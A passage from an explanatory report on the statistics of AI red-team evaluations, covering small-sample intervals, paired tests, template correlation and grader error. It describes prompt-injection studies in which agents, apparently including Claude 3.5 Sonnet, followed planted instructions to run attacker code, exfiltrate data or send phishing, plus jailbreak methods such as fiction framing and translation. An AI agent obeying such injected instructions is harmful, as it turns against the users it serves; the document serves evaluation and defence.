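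They tried three other methods besides the normal approximation and the Wilson interval. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact method behind the bound above, and its coverage never falls below the stated level. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here that every pass rate is equally likely, and updates it on the results. After *k* passes in *n* cases, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 9 out of 10 this gives 59% to 98%, almost the same as Wilson.

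In small samples, intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true rate much less often than their stated level. Even with 100 cases, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at all four sample sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single pass rate.

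The same set-up can be worked out exactly for ten cases, where average coverage is about 77% for the normal approximation and about 95% for Wilson. Coverage is usually worse than this average for red-team results, because true pass rates tend to be high. A system that really passes 95% of cases will pass all ten about 60% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Its coverage for this system is only 40%, compared with 91% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. Wilson's coverage is right on average over many possible rates but can fall a little short at a particular one, so evaluators who must not overstate safety have some reason to prefer the wider, exact Clopper–Pearson interval.

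Critics of Bayesian intervals usually object to the prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested a prior that treats every rate as equally likely when the true rates were all close to 83%. The intervals were too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of cases grew. For safety claims, intervals that are too wide are less harmful than intervals that are too narrow.

These results qualify Miller's advice to compute standard errors from the central limit theorem. Miller assumed a large number of questions, and the paper's examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of cases above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the data and the better methods are no harder to use. Miller also recommends comparing systems on the same questions, allowing for related questions and planning the sample size in advance. These recommendations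 don't depend on the interval formula and are at least as important for small suites.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson for a single rate. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff Arawjo chose partly by judgement, so it would report none for a category of ten. A Wilson interval of 60% to 98% is still much more informative than a bare 90%, but withholding statistics is reasonable when someone wants to rank systems on ten cases.

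### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Two systems run on the same cases tend to fail the same ones, so it helps to compare their results case by case. Cases that both systems pass or both fail don't show which is better, so only the cases where their results differ count. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, assuming the systems are equally good.

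If all *b* changed cases are losses, the two-sided *p*-value is 2 × (½)<sup>*b*</sup>. Five losses give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a significant result needs at least six losses when there are no gains. It needs eight losses if there is one gain, and ten if there are two.

C's net loss of three core cases could be three losses and no gains (*p* = 0.25), or as many as seven losses and four gains (*p* = 0.55). Neither result is close to significant, but that doesn't show that C is as good as A. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for estimating the size of such a difference. If C lost three cases and gained none, this interval runs from a 3-point gain to a 17-point loss.

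Pairing the results case by case makes the test more sensitive when enough results differ between the systems. Suppose another system passed 30 of the 40 core cases, failing six that A passed and passing none that A failed. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.031. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing and compares 36 of 40 with 30 of 40, gives 0.14. If developers publish only totals, outside readers can run only the weaker test. In Miller's terms, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two systems' results. In an example where the correlation is 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third.

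The simulation results differ somewhat on which paired method is best. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the systems. Arawjo finds the Bonett–Price interval does better than that model in the worst cases and runs much faster. For *p*-values, Arawjo prefers a version of McNemar's test called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. With mid-p, five one-way changes are enough instead of six. C's lowest possible *p*-value would be 0.125, so the choice of method does not affect the conclusion about C.

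A category of ten cases can detect little short of a collapse in the pass rate. Suppose a system's true pass rate in a category falls from 90% to 50%, and all cases are equally hard. The exact paired test would detect the fall only 19% of the time with ten cases, but 69% of the time with twenty. Doubling a category from ten to twenty cases therefore helps more than most other uses of the same effort.

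Miller gives a formula for planning the number of cases in advance:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, ω² is the variance between cases of the true difference between the systems, σ² is the average variance between runs of the same case, and *K* is the number of runs per case. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two *z* values add up to 2.8. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For ten cases, the same formula gives about 59 points with one run each and 34 points with ten runs each. These two figures are rough because the formula uses the normal approximation, but they show that reruns help and that ten cases are still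 too few.

Evaluators can establish a regression on an individual attack without the paired test. If A resists an attack in 20 out of 20 runs and C fails in 20 out of 20, C is worse on that attack. The paired test checks whether C is worse on attacks of that kind in general. After an inconclusive result like C's, rerunning the three to seven cases that A passed and C failed takes little effort and may be enough for a developer to find something to fix.

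### Looking at a dozen categories

Readers of a category table tend to look for the largest fall, and in a table of twelve categories, at least one category will usually have fallen. If each category has an independent test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. With the five categories of version 2, the chance is 23%.

Reading the table without a statistical test is worse. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each case in a suite of twelve categories with ten cases each, and evaluators run it twice without changing anything. In about 79% of such comparisons, at least one category appears to fall by 20 points or more, and in 30%, at least one appears to fall by 30 points or more. A reported decline in robustness to role-play from 90% to 70% could easily be due to chance.

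The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For twelve tests the level becomes 0.0042, and a significant result on the exact paired test requires at least nine cases to change, all in the same direction. In a category of ten, the old system would have to pass at least nine cases and the new one at most one. Arawjo warns that Bonferroni is too strict when the comparisons share items, and recommends other corrections that account for the overlap. Separate categories normally contain different cases, so those corrections would have little overlap to account for.

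The exact test is already very strict for small categories. In the example of the unchanged system, it would raise a false alarm in any one category only about once in 10,000 comparisons, because six of the ten cases would have to change in the same direction. The 46% applies to tests with an actual false alarm rate of 5%, which would require larger categories or a less cautious method. Evaluators with ten cases per category therefore choose between a test that almost never detects anything and a comparison by eye that is usually misleading.

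It helps to decide before the run which category matters most. If a developer has just retrained a system to resist prompt injection, that category deserves its own test at the full 5% level. Results in the other categories can suggest problems, which the evaluators then check with new cases.

### Cases that share a template

All of these calculations assume independent cases. Red teams often write a few templates and vary the details, so one weakness can cause several failures together. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the design effect:

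design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one.

Suppose A's ten core prompt injections came from two templates with five variations each, and the correlation was 0.5. The design effect would be 3, and the ten cases would carry about as much information as three independent ones. If the variations of a template always passed or failed together, the ten cases would carry only as much information as two independent ones, and writing more variations of the same templates would add none.

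Miller measured this on real data for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error. That makes the variance about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as a thousand independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error grew by only 10%. The correlation has to be measured for each suite, and a small suite gives a poor estimate of it.

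Kaur gives an example from safety testing. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters too, and readers can't calculate it from what Anthropic published. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would be wrong, because the 4 is a count of prompts.

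Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that in small samples these errors, too, produced intervals with poor coverage. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact interval formula, which is meant for whole numbers of independent trials. As a simple precaution, a report can print the number of templates beside the number of cases, as in "ten cases from two templates."

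### Borrowing information from other categories

Separate estimates for every category are noisy, while one estimate for all of them hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which a statistical model pulls each category's rate towards the average of all categories. In a simple version, the estimate for a category with *k* passes in *n* cases is

(*k* + *s*μ) / (*n* + *s*)

where μ is the average rate and *s* sets the strength of the pull, as if the category had *s* additional cases at the average rate. The model estimates *s* from how much the categories differ. The more alike they look, the stronger the pull.

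A's results on version 2 differ a lot between categories, and one standard estimate of *s* is about 4. With this value and an average of 75%, the estimate for role-play falls from 90% to 86%, and the one for multi-turn rises from 40% to 50%. Prompt injection has twice as many cases and moves less, from 65% to 67%. On average, these estimates are more accurate than the raw rates because extreme results in small categories are partly luck.

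*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling to decide when an evaluation has run long enough. It reports that partial pooling gives steadier estimates than either pooling all groups together or estimating each one separately, particularly when some groups have far fewer cases than others. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a comparison of two models on three tasks, one of which had few questions. A bootstrap interval for the average difference ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points. Because that range includes zero, it failed to detect a real difference between the models. A pooled statistical model reduced the noise from the small task, but it also used prior information about performance on the tasks.

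The estimates improve on average but get worse for unusual categories, which are often the ones a red team is looking for. Suppose a system passes 9 of 10 cases in each of eleven categories and 5 of 10 in a twelfth, for an average of 87%. Because eleven of the results are identical, the categories look very similar, and the same method of estimation gives an *s* of 62. The estimate for the weak category is then (5 + 62 × 0.867)/72, or 82%. A reader who saw eleven categories at 87% and one at 82% would have no reason to look further.

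If every category had a true rate of 87%, at least one of the twelve would do this badly about 7% of the time. The weak result could be luck, but a sensible red team would write more cases for that category before deciding. A full Bayesian analysis would allow for uncertainty about *s* and would usually move the category's estimate less toward the overall rate. It would still move the estimate in the wrong direction if the category is weak for a reason the others don't share. Evaluators who use partial pooling should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

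Researchers have begun to use such models on adversarial tests. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray account for both small samples and related prompts. They group similar prompts using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and then estimate performance with a hierarchical model (one with levels, such as prompts within groups). This reduced the average error on adversarial robustness benchmarks by between 4% and 73%. With a range that wide, a red team can't assume a large benefit for its own suite, but it can use the method even if nobody recorded which template each case came from.

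*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares several methods on question-answering tests and on tasks where models act as agents. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they did not. Hierarchical statistical models gave more stable results than resampling whole groups, and their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

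*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows one way to decide whether to pool results across categories. The trial compared novices who had help from language models with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models that kept the tasks separate and others that partially pooled them. They selected a pooled model using leave-one-out cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts each observation after being fitted to the others. A red team could run the same check, but it averages predictive performance over all the data, so it could select a model that predicts poorly for the one category that matters.

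### What a clean result is worth

Kaur approaches sample size by asking how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a system's failure rate is either *p* or half of *p*. A clean result on *n* independent prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of

[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. Passing all 520 is about 14 times as likely if a model's failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Passing all ten cases in a category is 3.2 times as likely at a failure rate of 10% as at 20%, which is moderate evidence against a very common failure. For a rare failure, ten passes are almost no evidence, since they are only 1.05 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

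The exact bound does not depend on any such pair of rates, so a developer can always report it. Zero failures in 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174.

Kaur also calculates when a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure. The two are equal at a failure rate of about

ln 2 / *n*

when the alternative is half that rate. For 520 prompts this is 0.13%. Above it, the clean result is the stronger evidence, and below it the single failure is. The paper presents this as a reply to people who dismiss benchmarks, and the calculation is correct, but it is easy to misread. Above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the *lower* rate, as in Kaur's example of 1% against 0.5%. At 1%, where Kaur says that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, both results point towards safety. A clean result outweighs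 a failure that points towards danger only between 0.13% and 0.27%. None of this reduces the value of a reproduced failure as proof that the system can fail.

Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes many more prompts than putting a limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that each system needs about 3,679 prompts with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A comparison using AdvBench would detect that fall 22.6% of the time, and one using HarmBench, a similar set of 400 prompts, 18.7% of the time. The same formula gives about 155 cases per system for a fall from 20% to 10%. These figures assume independent samples. Running both systems on the same cases would usually reduce the number needed, but categories of ten or twenty cases would still be far too small.

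For very rare harms, even a huge suite would not be enough. Suppose evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and see no failures. For any failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, that result is less than twice as likely at half the rate as at the full rate. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that may be this rare.

A small number of tests can give much stronger evidence if each one separates safe systems from unsafe ones well. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also against 85% of safe ones, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur invented these numbers, but the point matters for harder suites, because cases that defeat every system don't help distinguish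 safe systems from unsafe ones. To estimate the 90%, evaluators would need a system they know to be unsafe, and estimating the 10% is harder still.

Such a campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. A second trial has to start over with another operator or a new random seed and use no information from the first.

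Kaur's paper is a preprint, and its power figures use assumed failure rates because few rates have been published for leading models. Any reasonable change in those assumptions would alter the exact percentages for each benchmark, but not the conclusion that 520 prompts can provide some information about a 1% failure rate and almost none about a 0.01% rate.

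## Experiments that held the system fixed and changed the test

Several groups of researchers have kept a model fixed and changed something about the test, such as the attacks, the number of attempts or the grader. Any difference between the scores must then come from the test or from chance. Some of the differences are very large, which shows that a score depends on both the system and the test. These experiments don't show how often scores from published suites mislead readers, because the researchers mostly made changes they expected to matter.

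### New attacks on the same agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, ran one of the clearest of these experiments and published it in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent (a model that can use software tools) built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a test bed from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking). In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. While doing it, the agent reads material in which an attacker has planted instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task.

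The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace and testing them on held-out user tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so the agent's pass rate fell from 89% to 19% with the same model.

Attacks that worked during development may have worked partly by luck, but the held-out tasks had no part in development, so that luck can't explain the 81%. If CAISI compared several new attacks on the held-out tasks and reported the best, the figure is a little too high, but not by anything close to 70 points. A change this large would be detectable even in a category of ten cases. If the number of successful attacks rose from one to eight, with no changes in the other direction, the exact paired test would give a *p*-value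 of 0.016.

The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the red teamers had written them for Workspace. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about an agent's environment.

CAISI notes that this version of Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version. A developer could easily make that improvement look like a large drop in robustness by publishing the new model's result on the new attacks next to the old model's result on the old attacks. Mixing old and new attacks would only reduce the apparent drop. If a third of the cases used the new attack, the composition formula would give an attack success rate of about 34%. Running the new attacks on the older model would not settle which model is safer, because the red teamers designed those attacks to beat the newer one.

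### Averages over unequal tasks

CAISI also added malicious tasks in three risk areas that AgentDojo had not covered, so the original results included no rates for them. In remote code execution, the agent downloads and runs an attacker's program. In database exfiltration, it sends out the user's data in bulk. In automated phishing, it writes personalised deceptive emails to people the user is due to meet. The agent frequently followed the attacker's instructions in all three areas.

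To see what an average can hide, CAISI took five malicious tasks:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

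The average success rate across the five tasks was 57%, but individual tasks ranged from far below that to far above it. A task's success rate also didn't track how much harm it would do. The malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks, while stealing the user's files had a low success rate but would be far worse than sending a harmless email. The average gives all five tasks equal weight, so blocking a task that always succeeded would lower it by 20 points, even if that task was the harmless email.

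AgentDojo's overall rate similarly depends most on its largest environment. *SecOPD* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, lists 949 combinations of a user task and a malicious task in version 1.2.1: 560 in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack. Workspace therefore has 59% of the weight in the overall rate and Slack has 11%. A 20-point rise in an agent's rate in Slack alone would raise its overall rate by 2.2 points, while the same rise in Workspace alone would raise it by 11.8.

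### A newer experiment with an automated attacker

CAISI tested a model from 2024, and developers have released many since. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on several models and ten defences. They compared AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with an automated attacker, a language model that rewrites the planted instructions over six rounds. The attacker receives the success rate of each attempt, but it has no access to the agent's internals and isn't told which defence is running.

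These are the attack success rates for four of the defences, all protecting an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter screen what the agent reads, while DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent can do. PIGuard has the best result of the four against the fixed attack and the third best against the adapted one. The increase from the fixed attack to the adapted one ranges from 3.8 to 28 points, so no single correction could convert one score into the other.

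The increases are smaller on models newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adapted attack raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the rate against DRIFT from 0.3% to 1.5%. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on that model, so any defence would have looked excellent against it. Both rates rose, as in CAISI's study, but a rise of 70 points is clearly not typical.

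The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, especially against weak defences. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a rule that the adapted attack must differ from every attack the search started with, so the attacker could not reuse one that already worked. A new test can therefore be easier than the old one even when its designers meant it to be harder.

CAISI used held-out tasks, which makes its result easier to interpret. The automated attacker picks the attempt that hijacks the most user tasks. If those tasks are also in the final test, part of the measured rise comes from selection, although having only six rounds limits the size of this effect. The two studies' overall rates aren't comparable anyway, because Ma and colleagues used Banking, Slack and Travel but not Workspace.

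They also sorted the results by how much the user's request leaves open. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 43.3% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount or a recipient, and 87.5% when the request left the choice of action to the material, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash also rose, from 36.2% to 54.6% to 83.3%.

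A table by type of malicious task could reflect this effect by accident. If the phishing cases happened to use open-ended requests and the data theft cases used precise ones, the agent would look more vulnerable to phishing even if the type of task made no difference. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly object to comparing types of harm, because evaluators rarely check that the prompts are equally difficult. They compare it to giving a novice-level test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

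An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it completes fewer tasks of all kinds. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half because they removed harmless content it needed. Readers need to see the completion rate next to the attack success rate to notice this.

Some studies change the cases along with the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but adaptive attacks on 40, chosen separately for each model because it is vulnerable on them. This saves effort and is reasonable for comparing defences on one model. But the gap between the fixed and adaptive rates reflects both stronger attacks and more vulnerable cases, and the adaptive rates of two models come from different cases.

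### One attempt or many

An evaluator can also change a score by allowing more attempts with the same cases and attacks. By the earlier formula, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. This probability is 98% when *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the number of responses per prompt in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, and the rates for individual tasks changed a lot. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average would be nearly 100%. An average of 80% means that nearly every attempt failed in some cases, while attempts succeeded easily in others.

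The temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how this spread affects repeated attempts. They gave their 100 requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta, under 49 settings that control how it picks its words, and collected 49 responses to each request at each setting. As the settings made the output more random, the success rate of a single response stayed mostly flat at about 20%, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses increased.

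The two rates diverged because the more random settings changed how the successes were spread over the requests. For many requests, the chance of success went down, but other requests moved from practically no chance to a small one. Over 49 attempts, a small chance counts for a lot. Here are three invented ways in which 100 requests could produce the same single-response rate:

| Chance of success per response | One response | At least one success in 49 |
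|---|---|---|
| 20 requests always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| 18 always succeed, 82 succeed 2.5% of the time | 20% | 76% |
| All 100 succeed 20% of the time | 20% | almost 100% |

Calculating the last column from the middle one requires the rates for individual requests. Putting the average rate into the formula gives the bottom row, the highest possible value.

The single-response rate was also flat on a second set of 160 requests, but it rose more clearly with temperature on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, so the flat rate isn't a general rule. The researchers also found that settings meant to produce the same response every time occasionally produced different ones, so an evaluator who reruns an unchanged system with randomness apparently turned off may still see a few results change.

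Sending unmodified requests repeatedly also gives a stronger baseline than most studies use. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different grader, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the best method's advantage may come from the extra attempts.

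Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, a grader that follows a written scoring guide counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests (50%). One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%, so most of these successes were probably real. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time.

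The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. In the same study, a method that places the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. A method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches and could generate up to 25 responses. When the researchers allowed both methods five responses and gave the rewording method a single search, fiction succeeded on 66% and rewording on 16%. This second comparison changed the search as well as the number of responses, and nobody repeated the whole experiment to measure chance variation. Still, a table of results by type of attack should state how many attempts each type had, because the ranking may otherwise reflect the effort put into each attack.

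In the invented suite, A's published result is 9 of 10 role-play cases passed, with one attempt at each. Suppose its evaluators instead allow five attempts and count a case as failed if any attempt succeeds. The published result is compatible with two different outcomes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success on every case, A's expected pass rate falls from 90% to 59%. If A always fails the same case and always passes the other nine, its pass rate stays at 90%.

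### Grader error

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack that succeeded, or it can count a success where the attack failed. Let α be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the grader counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

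observed attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The grader is right about 80% of the responses from both, yet the observed rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on them. These numbers imply that it catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so most of its mistakes there are misses. The corresponding figures for the second system are 90% and 30%, so most of the mistakes are false alarms.

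A fair comparison of two versions of a system requires using the same grader for both, but that is not enough. If a developer changes how a model words its refusals, the grader may start to misread them, and the new version will seem worse. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often counted a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

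The same thing can happen between categories. Suppose attacks really succeed 10% of the time in both direct requests and role-play, and the grader flags 90% of the successes in each. It also wrongly flags 2% of failed direct requests, because a plain refusal is easy to recognise, and 20% of failed role-play attacks, because the system often continues the story without giving the attacker anything useful.

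| Category | True rate | Successes caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Role-play | 10% | 90% | 20% | 27% |

The system's apparent weakness in role-play is not real. Running more cases would not help, because even a thousand per category would give narrow confidence intervals around the wrong rates. False alarms matter most for safe systems, since the observed failure rate of a system that never fails equals the false positive rate.

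Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should test a grader on the whole procedure, including the repeated attempts, as well as on single responses. Their experiment with 100 responses per request may show the effect. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success for all 50 requests, while the grader with a scoring guide counted 25. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

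In the same study, the graders disagreed widely about attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages. The researchers tested eight attack methods on three models with 50 requests each, giving 150 results per method. The search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the translation attacks as successes, a trained classifier counted 62.7%, and the grader with a scoring guide counted 2.7%. Translation was the strongest of the eight methods according to the first two graders and the weakest according to the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses to these attacks and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which doesn't help an attacker even though it contains no refusal.

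No grader was consistently the strictest. The trained classifier reported a 0% success rate for the fictional-scenario method, while the grader with a scoring guide reported 37.3%. If only one grader's results were published, the choice of grader would strongly affect which attacks the models appeared to resist. The study has no independent human labels for individual responses, so it measures how much the graders disagree, not how often each is wrong.

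*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes human labels for 6,642 responses. The researchers ran five attack methods against four openly available models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. They compared the human labels with the verdicts of four automated graders on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pair of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time. On responses to unmodified requests, one widely used grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger model, Gemma 27B. Average accuracy also varied between attack methods and between types of harm, and this variation can produce false differences in a category table.

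These accuracies are lower than a red team should expect on its full set of responses, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when its content was wrong or useless. Their labels would therefore differ on some responses from those of a grader that scores useful content, even if that grader worked correctly.

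The false alarms changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate generated a very large number of responses and kept the one most likely to be harmful. It had the lowest rate once the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add successes the grader missed.

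Using several graders did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that graders handled best worked better, raising average accuracy to 70%. This makes the scores more reliable, but a suite built this way would lean towards harms that are easy to recognise, and a category such as subtle propaganda might shrink or disappear.

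If evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For role-play in the example above, this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%, the correct rate. But the error rates must come from human-labelled responses, separately for each category and system. Suppose evaluators label 20 harmless role-play responses and find that the grader flagged four. The Wilson interval for the FPR runs from 8% to 42%. At 8%, the corrected attack success rate would be 23%, and at 42% it would be negative.

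With a suite of 60 cases, it is simpler for people to read every response. They should read passes as well as failures, without knowing which system produced each response, and apply the same written criterion in every category.

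## System cards and competitions in which the tests were made harder

Developers of large AI models usually publish a system card with each release, which describes the model and the safety tests they ran on it. OpenAI has replaced the tests of forbidden requests in its cards with harder ones several times since 2024, and it has usually published the results by category. It also runs some older models on the newer tests, so readers can sometimes see how one model's scores differ between two versions of a test.

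Most of the figures below are for OpenAI's *not_unsafe* metric, the share of responses that a grader model judges not to break OpenAI's policies. This section gives that pass rate as a percentage.

### The first harder set

In its system card for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) reported results on a standard set of forbidden requests and on a "challenging" set that it wrote to measure further progress.

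| Model | Standard set | Challenging set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 71.3% |
| o1-mini | 99% | 93.2% |
| o1-preview | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| o1 | 100% | 92% |

The four models score within a point of each other on the standard set, but GPT-4o is more than 20 points behind the rest on the challenging set. Moving to the challenging set lowered GPT-4o's score by 27.7 points and o1's by only 8. Running GPT-4o on both sets was a bridge run. Without it, readers could only have compared o1's 92% on the challenging set with GPT-4o's 99% on the standard set, which would have looked like a 7-point loss instead of a 20.7-point gain.

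The same card has a third set of harmful conversations. OpenAI took these from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, choosing the 200 in each category that its moderation filter scored highest. GPT-4o passed 94.5% of them. Its pass rate on forbidden content was therefore 99%, 94.5% or 71.3%, depending on how OpenAI chose the conversations.

### Production Benchmarks

By the summer of 2025, the standard set no longer distinguished between OpenAI's models. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with software tools, scored between 98.8% and 100% in every category. In the agent's system card, OpenAI introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks and warned readers to expect lower scores.

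The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports both sets side by side for two models that anyone can download. OpenAI described the standard set as saturated and planned to stop publishing it. The new set, Production Benchmarks, has conversations with many turns and less straightforward requests. Three categories have essentially the same name in both tables. Each cell below gives the standard score first and the Production Benchmarks score second.

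| Category | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 98.3%, 57.3% | 99.1%, 65.8% | 100%, 69.2% |
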